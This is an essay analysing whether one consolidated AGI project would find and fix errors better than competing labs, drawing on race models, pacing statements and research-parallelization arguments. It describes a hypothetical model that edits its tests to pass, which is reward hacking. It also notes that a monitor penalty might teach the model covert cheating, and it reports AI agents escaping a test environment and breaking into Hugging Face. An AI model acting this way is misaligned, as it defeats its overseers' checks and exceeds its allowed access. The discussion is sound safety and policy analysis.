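# Would a single AGI project correct its errors better than several competing ones?

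## What would a single AGI project be, and what errors would it have to correct?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build it, and they compete for customers and investors. Some people would prefer a single project, partly because they expect that one with no rivals, and with the experts and records in one place, would find and fix its errors more reliably than separate companies do. Critics reply that a single project would also have a single set of blind spots.

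### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill sets a higher bar, requiring a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* sets the bar higher still, with AGI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A treaty that took effect once AGI was developed would therefore bind developers earlier under OpenAI's definition than under the commission's, possibly by years.

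Developers train a model by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does well on its training tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that alignment remains an open research problem for systems more intelligent than people.

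Consolidation means bringing frontier AGI development into one project, whether by merger, government control or an international monopoly.

### Forms of consolidation

An early version of the idea required no new institution. In its charter, OpenAI expressed concern that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would presumably have decided whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to qualify, which weakens the promise.

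OpenAI's April 2026 principles omit the promise, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), instead anticipated periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commits OpenAI to cooperating with its rivals at times, but they would remain rivals. OpenAI kept the charter on its website after publishing the new principles, so the omission is not a formal repeal.

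A merger of companies would go further. In October 2026 Altman described three "endgames" for advanced AI to OpenAI's staff, according to press accounts including The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). In what he called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories would merge or run their research through one international consortium, which would supply models to the participating countries. Altman seemed to prefer a second option, in which the companies would stay separate under an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the third, which he called "terrible", one company builds AI that can improve itself and uses the resulting wealth to cut every rival off from computing hardware. That would also lead to a single project, but without anyone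 else's agreement.

新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) recalls a November 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI's board, having just dismissed Altman, asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to replace him as chief executive and raised the possibility of merging the two companies. Amodei declined both.

The best-known government proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its twelve members unanimously approved a report whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI before other countries. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence supply. It did not ask for rival companies to close or merge, though people often cite the recommendation as a call for consolidation. The programme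 it proposed could leave several American developers in business, with the government as a very large customer.

Hastings-Woodhouse examined a stronger version, in which the US government brings all AGI development under its direct control. This might not require nationalisation. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, the government could perhaps compel companies to accept its contracts and take control of so much computing power that no one else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is contested. The journalist Ackerman (October 2026) argued for outright public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

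MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most detailed of the international designs. The model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a global communications satellite network. The nine founding members would be:

- the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes"
- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill counts as essential to the supply of advanced chips.

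Other countries, including China, could join later. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries in good standing would receive 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to later members and companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

With those shares, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. They include which company gets the development contract, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The United States could block any of these but could not approve one alone. If every share carried a vote, all nine founders together would have 67 percent, just above the threshold. Halting a training run is not on the list of major decisions,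 but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model weights.

A ban on frontier training outside the project makes it a monopoly. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training) unless the project approved. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could move the threshold as training methods improved. Countries that broke the rule would lose their share of the benefits and their access to AI-related trade. Smaller models would remain legal everywhere. MacAskill proposes this tentatively and has grown more hesitant since first writing it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary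 commercial incentives will solve alignment.

A single AGI project could include or exclude China, and it could give the work to one contractor or several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of Western efforts only. It concludes that the gap between good and bad versions of a single project matters more than the choice between one project and several, and that centralising would probably do net harm because it would concentrate power. That judgement is about consolidation as a whole, and a project that concentrated power dangerously could still be good at fixing its technical mistakes.

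None of these plans had come about by December 2026. Several companies still compete at the frontier, though they have moved towards cooperating as separate firms. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Even this limited cooperation raised antitrust concerns (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders called on the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI should exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

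### The steps of error correction

To correct an error, someone has to notice it, find its cause, decide to act, repair it and check the repair. An invented but ordinary case shows how each step can go wrong.

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever the finished program passes a set of automatic tests. The model learns to edit the tests so that they pass, and leaves the program broken. This is hard to notice because the scores look excellent. The company may first find out when a customer's program crashes, or when an engineer happens to read a log and sees that a test file has changed. One engineer suspects a badly worded instruction and another suspects the training data. They need the training records to find the cause, and the records show that some exercises left the test files unlocked, so the model earned rewards for cheating.

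Somebody with authority now has to decide whether to hold the next release, which is a week away. Customers like the product, and most of the model's work is fine. If the managers hold the release, the engineers can lock the files and train the model again. A cheaper repair would be to penalise the model each time a monitor catches it editing a test, but this might only train it to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. So the last step is to test the repaired model on new exercises, ideally with people who did not design the repair. If the model still cheats in a different way, the engineers have to start again.

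An error is corrected only if every step succeeds. If each of the five had a 90 percent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the whole sequence would work about 59 percent of the time, and making one step perfect would raise that only to about 66 percent. Better detection achieves nothing if managers never agree to act. A change in how AI development is organised could easily help with one step and hurt another, for instance by giving engineers better records for diagnosis while removing the customer or competitor who would have noticed the fault.

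A project would also have to correct errors outside the model. Its tests might miss a dangerous ability, or its security might have a hole. Its leaders might be wrong about how hard alignment is. There is little scientific consensus on this, and Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that alignment could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. An error of judgement like that is probably the hardest kind to notice, because it doesn't immediately cause a crash or a failed test.

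### Errors that nobody can undo

The error in the software example is recoverable. A customer loses some work, the company retrains the model, and everyone learns from the mistake. Most engineering improves through failures that people survive and study.

Some AI errors might be irreversible. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, so developers may not be able to solve alignment by trial and error. The theft of a model's weights is another example, because the owner cannot recall the copies. Such errors could occur before a model is released, either during training or while a company is using it internally.

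Developers have to complete all five steps before an error of this kind causes harm, so they must work from indirect evidence, mostly the behaviour of weaker systems. If deception and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success, as the model did with the tests) prove hard to remove from today's models, that is some evidence that alignment is difficult. Remedies that keep working as models grow would be evidence that it is easier. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that technical teams report a worrying capability well before it reaches the level at which the project must pause, to leave time for a decision.

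Whether a mistake can be repaired also affects how much delay is worth accepting to avoid it. When mistakes are reparable, a team can reasonably accept a few failures to save months of checking. But small risks of irreparable mistakes add up. If a team makes fifty decisions that each carry an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, its chance of avoiding disaster is only about 60 percent, even though each risk may look acceptable alone. Needless halts do harm too. They delay work, and if an organisation stops for every alarm, its people may stop taking the alarms seriously.

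### The case for one project, and the objection

Advocates of consolidation give five reasons to expect better error correction from it:

- With no competitor about to overtake them, managers would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety.
- Some checks take months however many people work on them, and a project without rivals could afford to wait for the results.
- Researchers now spread across several companies could work on the same problems together.
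- Staff could examine every frontier model and every incident record, including those that companies now keep from one another.
- Leaders could stop development without another developer carrying on in their place. MacAskill expects great value even from short pauses, each lasting only some months.

The main objection is that one project may become a monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same methods and assumptions. A single flaw would then affect all the work, and the people checking it would tend to miss the same things. Consolidation would also remove outsiders who might catch what the insiders missed. Forethought warned in its 2024 note that fewer people would have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.

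## Would removing competitors remove the pressure to cut corners?

Advocates of a single project expect its managers to take more care, because no competitor could overtake them while they checked their work. This assumes that rivalry makes developers less careful today, and that they would take more care without rivals.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about rivalry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first AI under these rules:

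1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The model counts only the winner's safety, so it leaves out any extra danger from several teams each making a risky attempt. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are close in ability, and skimping on precautions can easily decide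 the race.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In one case, there are two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its AI then avoids disaster nine times in ten, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the added risk of disaster from a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. Each team's expected payoff is then only 0.25, half of what it was under total safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

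The same comparison gives the general formula. With n teams, lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds ε of risk, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, teams choose total safety.

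The results change if teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

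More teams and more enmity between them both increase the pressure to cut corners. Less intuitively, so does knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it were more careful, the runner-up would have reason to take more risk and overtake it.

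Adding teams can reduce the danger, contrary to the general rule, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The risk is small either way, so this is a weak reason to want more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge.

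### What a team without rivals would do

The formulas cover races between two or more teams, but the case of one team is easy to work out. A lone team wins at any level of safety, so it loses nothing by choosing full safety (s = 1), which reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

That result depends on how the model treats safety. Each team sets its own safety level and knows exactly what it is, so a team that sets it to 1 has a safe system by assumption. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement but left it out. The dispute about error correction is over this uncertainty, since a project can want total safety, spend years working on it, and still be wrong about whether it has achieved it.

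Suppose we add to the model a number q for how well the winning team understands its own system, so that its AI works with probability qs instead of s. This multiplies every payoff by q, so it doesn't change what racing teams choose. With q = 0.8, the two teams in the worked case still set their dials to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If they merge and turn the dial to 1, the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. The remaining risk comes from the team's incomplete understanding of its system, which good intentions can't fix.

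If merging also makes people worse at noticing their mistakes, as the monoculture objection predicts, the merged project still does better as long as q stays above 0.4, half its original value. This result assumes a fierce race. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities, the teams already choose total safety, so a merger gains nothing and any fall in q makes it harmful. How much outside criticism is worth losing to end the race therefore depends on how fierce the race is.

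### What developers said in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that competition makes it very hard for any one company or country to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together.

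The AI workers wanted the option to slow down but were not asking to do so yet, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

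The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman told reporters that pacing development was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarised its position as a promise that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself if necessary, and a warning that it could not do the job alone. Pachocki also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

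Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly distinguished what one company can do alone from what it can't. He wrote that Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators access like that of employees, but that limits on the rate of progress would have to wait for coordination among companies. Some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

Most of this testimony is about speed. It doesn't establish that anyone skipped a check, because a company could feel unable to slow down and still check its models thoroughly. Amodei came closer to describing pressure to cut corners in a January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. He predicted that the intensity of the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the risks of AI acting against its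 developers' intentions.

The witnesses also have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company might well like a rule that keeps the companies in their current order. That motive can't explain all the signatures, because they came from several competing companies, which can't all be in the lead. A company can evidently resist the pressure, since OpenAI paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face break-in.

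There is some experimental evidence that rivalry changes behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all drove unsafe choices, which participants' taste for risk alone did not explain. If companies behave similarly, putting cautious people in charge would not be enough. But companies may behave differently, because volunteers in a stylised game have little to lose and no lawyers, safety departments or reputations to consider.

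The evidence makes it likely that competition pushes developers to go faster than many of their own staff think wise. There is much less evidence about how many errors go uncorrected as a result.

### Rivalry inside the project

In a Forethought note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that merging would reduce racing between Western developers, but they doubt the reduction would be large, partly because teams within the project might still race each other.

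Teams within a single project could compete for computing power, promotion or credit for a breakthrough. They would probably mind losing less than companies do, since they would share in the project's success whichever team came first. In the race model, that means low enmity. They would also know much about one another's progress. For two teams with μ = 1 and public capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 percent to about 10 percent. Managers could reduce it further by imposing the same standard on both teams. Internal rivalry therefore reduces the benefit of removing competitors but preserves most of it, unless managers reward whichever team finishes first.

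Managers may also hurry for reasons unrelated to competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through it, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that held all three to the pace that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. A lone laboratory would choose the same slow pace under the same equations, because it has nobody to beat and bears the whole danger itself. But if the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent. A single project whose sponsors insisted on a similar deadline would lose more than half of the benefit of having no rivals.

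Gan's figures are illustrative. The 75 percent input comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With an input of 25 percent, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent. Delay helps only because Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up month by month. Gan also assumes that the laboratories know how dangerous their systems are, as the teams in the 2013 model do.

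### Rules instead of a merger

Hadshar and Davidson also reply that government regulation could temper a race between separate companies. This weakens the case for merging more than internal rivalry does. If a rule can remove most of the pressure to cut corners, the right comparison is between a single project and several well-regulated ones, and merging should be credited only with any further reduction in pressure.

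In Gan's model, a lone laboratory moves at the same speed as several laboratories under a binding rule on pace. Partial measures reduce the risk much less. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace by itself, its two rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule for everyone would bring. This fits what the laboratories' leaders said about acting alone. If every laboratory must instead raise safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, with no limit on speed, the laboratories put all the rest into research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

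So a regulation has to bind everyone and limit speed. As of December 2026, the companies were under no such rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits. Hadshar and Davidson think it is "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing. But they list the failure of regulation among the main ways their judgement against centralisation could be wrong, because good rules are hard to write for such a new field. However, creating a monopoly would also take a capable government, and probably a more intrusive one than regulation would.

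Rivals might restrain themselves even without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm is beyond it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or pace themselves. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for the threshold to catch up.

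Seeing each other's progress helps the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while in the 2013 model it usually hurt. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just tempts them to take more risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know where the threshold is. Real firms that underestimated the danger might race when they should wait, and a merged project with the same mistaken estimate would have no reason to wait either.

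### Competition that rewards safety

Competition can also make developers more careful. According to Hadshar and Davidson, it gives companies a reason to scrutinise their competitors' systems, to publish safety research to look more responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

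This is a company's account of its own good influence. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that rival laboratories may instead have adopted similar safety frameworks because they faced the same regulatory pressure. Still, the hiring mechanism is plausible, and it would disappear in a single project. A researcher who disliked the project's safety practices would have no other frontier developer to join, so threatening to leave would put less pressure on the project.

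This reply weakens the argument more than any other, because it challenges the assumption that less competition means more care. Its strength probably depends on the kind of error. Customers notice when an AI crashes or insults them, and can buy from someone else. They are much less likely to notice that an AI has learned to edit its tests, though a competitor's engineers might if they can examine the system closely enough. When neither customers nor competitors can see a fault, a company gains little by being careful and loses time, so the pressure to cut corners is strongest where errors are hardest to find. Hadshar and Davidson don't claim to know how the two effects balance.

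### A merged West and China

Merging Western developers would still leave competition from China, and could either ease or intensify it. Pooling Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which would make it easier to go slowly later. But a merged project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, which would shrink the lead. China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it harder to approve a delay at the crucial moment. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the race would intensify, though they allow that China might lack the computing power to keep up.

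Statements from 2026 suggest that the politics would be difficult. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China calls the American proposals a "Cold War tactic". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when a country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, so Bessent's reasoning could help cause the behaviour he predicts.

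In the 2013 model, such a merger could fail to help. Suppose it replaced five mildly hostile developers with two bitterly opposed national projects. With μ = 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 percent both for five teams at an enmity of 0.5 and for two teams at an enmity of 1, so the fall in numbers and the rise in hostility cancel out. This reply could therefore remove the benefit of a Western project, or reverse it if the hostility grew enough. A worldwide project that included China from the start would avoid this problem, but MacAskill's plan would face it at first because China could join only later.

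## Is alignment research short of time, of people or of different ideas?

A merged project that slowed down would have more time than today's companies, and more researchers than any one of them. It might also pursue fewer approaches to alignment. Whether that is a good trade depends on what alignment research lacks most.

### Work that extra people can't speed up

Some tasks take a certain amount of calendar time however many people or machines work on them, because each step has to wait for the one before. This is called serial time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, built a toy model around it in 2022. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

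- 900 person-years divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years.
- The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Researchers can work on all four at once, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. Suppose someone's work completes all 900 person-years of the divisible research but also brings AGI forward by two years. When AGI arrives after 24 years, each of the long pieces is still a year from completion. The field has done 996 of its 1,000 person-years of research but doesn't know how to align the AGI, and hiring a thousand more people would not have helped.

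Soares was arguing against researchers who justify speeding up AI by the alignment work it makes possible. But in the same model, a merger that moved the deadline from 24 years back to 26 would turn failure into success without anyone having a new idea.

A delay only helps if it is long enough. In Gan's model, a laboratory with no rivals gains a little over four years, which is decisive if the longest piece of serial work takes five years but useless if it takes 25.

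Soares's figures are invented, and the dispute is over how much alignment work resembles the four long pieces. His examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which each needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Observing how an existing AI behaves is much easier to divide, since many people could study the same system at once.

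A June 2026 post called *PSA* set off a long argument about this. One participant held that AI had advanced by trial and error, guided by a narrow understanding of current systems, and that alignment would too. Another replied that a failed experiment on a superintelligent AI could be fatal. They also argued over historical examples. Einstein stated the principle behind general relativity in 1907 but didn't reach the full equations until 1915, and most of the experimental confirmation came later. On the other side, physicists built the first experimental nuclear piles before anyone had a developed theory of reactors.

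Both sides could be right about different stages. Trial and error may be enough for AI systems slightly more capable than people, and those systems might then help with the theory needed for stronger ones. The serial work would still exist, but AI would do much of it, perhaps far faster than a person could. That is a hope about future systems, and a project that relied on it would need time to test it.

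### Do researchers add up?

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, talented newcomers open new directions rather than speed up old ones. He saw no synergy between the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early leaders, and thought that later arrivals had accelerated neither. He had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in a single direction, and failed. In his deliberately crude example, if every approach took 30 years to succeed, pursuing a hundred at once would still take 30 years.

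If Soares is right, putting all the experts in one organisation would achieve little, because they would continue on separate paths. But he conceded that assistants and good support might make a leading researcher about twice as fast. In the toy model, doubling the speed of the people on the four long pieces would cut the minimum from 25 years to 12.5, a saving much larger than the two years at stake. Either a rich single project or a rich company could afford that support.

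Other researchers replied that splitting up makes sense while nobody knows which directions will work. Early researchers find the dead ends, and later ones can join whatever looks promising. Soares thinks this pattern is healthy and worries only that it may not save much time.

The 30-year illustration also leaves out luck. Suppose each approach takes 30 years on average, and its chance of succeeding in the next year stays the same however long it has been running. The first of four independent approaches then succeeds after seven and a half years on average, the same as if the researchers' efforts had added up perfectly on a single approach. If instead every approach needs ten years of groundwork followed by a random period averaging 20 years, four approaches cut the average wait from 30 years to 15, and no number of approaches can bring it below ten. More attempts also improve the quality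 of the best one, especially if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest.

Suppose four approaches to alignment each have a 30 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴). If all four rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30 percent. If each approach needs six years and AGI is five years away, the chance that any of them works in time is zero, whether or not they are independent.

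Suppose the four independent approaches belong to racing companies with five years left. A merger would give the companies seven years but turn their approaches into variations on one idea. It would raise the chance of success from zero to 30 percent if the work takes six years, but lower it from 76 to 30 percent if the work takes four. Merging therefore offers better odds only if the work is at least 60 percent likely to take six years rather than four.

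That threshold depends heavily on how many independent approaches the merged project's management would keep going. With two, the project would have a 51 percent chance of success, and merging would be worthwhile once the longer time was about 33 percent likely. Putting everyone on a single approach could make it more likely to work, but its chance of success would have to rise from 30 to 76 percent to match four independent attempts.

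### How many researchers can work at once

Soares drew on his experience of a small field. Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, treats the same problem as a general feature of research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same things twice. A laboratory that doubles its resources may not double its useful output, because a second copy of a discovery is nearly worthless.

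In standard economic models, research can have diminishing returns, but technology can still advance at any speed with enough researchers. Trammell's model limits that speed, because useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers and equipment or "parallelization technology" (the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results). If a project has 1,000 researchers but can coordinate only 600, the other 400 add nothing until the tools improve.

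Part of the ceiling comes from the experiments. A training run is a long series of computations, many of which need the result of an earlier one. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment. The rest of the ceiling comes from coordination, because researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions.

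Trammell's main interest is in what happens once AI does the research on AI. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling doesn't matter and progress explodes as in the standard models.
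- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't go on accelerating.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

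The worry is that extra labour, however much is added, can't speed up alignment research as much as it can speed up research that makes AI more capable. A large supply of AI labour would then advance capabilities faster than safety, and safety researchers would need someone to slow the capabilities work. A single project could decide to do that, while competing companies would have to agree to it.

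*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a less drastic assumption, estimating progress by raising the number of researchers to the power of 3/4. Four times as many researchers then work about 2.8 times as fast (4^0.75), so they finish in 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if speed rose in proportion to their number. Returns could get worse as the workforce grows, because people would divide up the easiest tasks first.

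The same formula gives a rough limit on how much pooling could speed up research. If four equal companies do exactly the same research in secret, merging them makes progress up to 2.8 times as fast. Merging them gains nothing if they already publish everything and never repeat one another's work. Real companies are somewhere in between. The exponent is an estimate for technology in general, and it could be much lower for alignment.

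Using AIs as researchers adds a further difficulty, because copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell says that even if every instance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. Until then, a project that ran all its research on its single best model would have an enormous workforce but few different ideas. Several companies using their own models would probably have a wider range of ideas, depending on how alike those models are.

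### Why mathematics went faster

In mathematics, AI teams compressed years of work into days in 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive effort to check it, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took about another year to repair it. The published proof was 129 pages long.

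A computer can check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only after somebody has rewritten it in a formal language such as Lean, with even the trivial steps spelled out. Mathematicians expected that to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who led the effort, had a five-year grant for it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete version that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

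Using many agents was not enough to achieve this. Anthropic found that in the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of theorem statements and their dependencies, so any agent can see what needs proving next. It is a parallelization technology in Trammell's sense.

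The map works because Lean can check every piece. An agent can build on a theorem that another agent proved without trusting that agent or even reading the proof. The agents also had Wiles's argument to follow, so they weren't searching for a new idea. Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result.

Alignment has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because no program can examine a trained model and certify that it will not deceive its developers. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people evaluate it. Some fields have a number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, researchers interpret messy results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment or check it with mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, people can only think and argue,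 and they often go on disagreeing.

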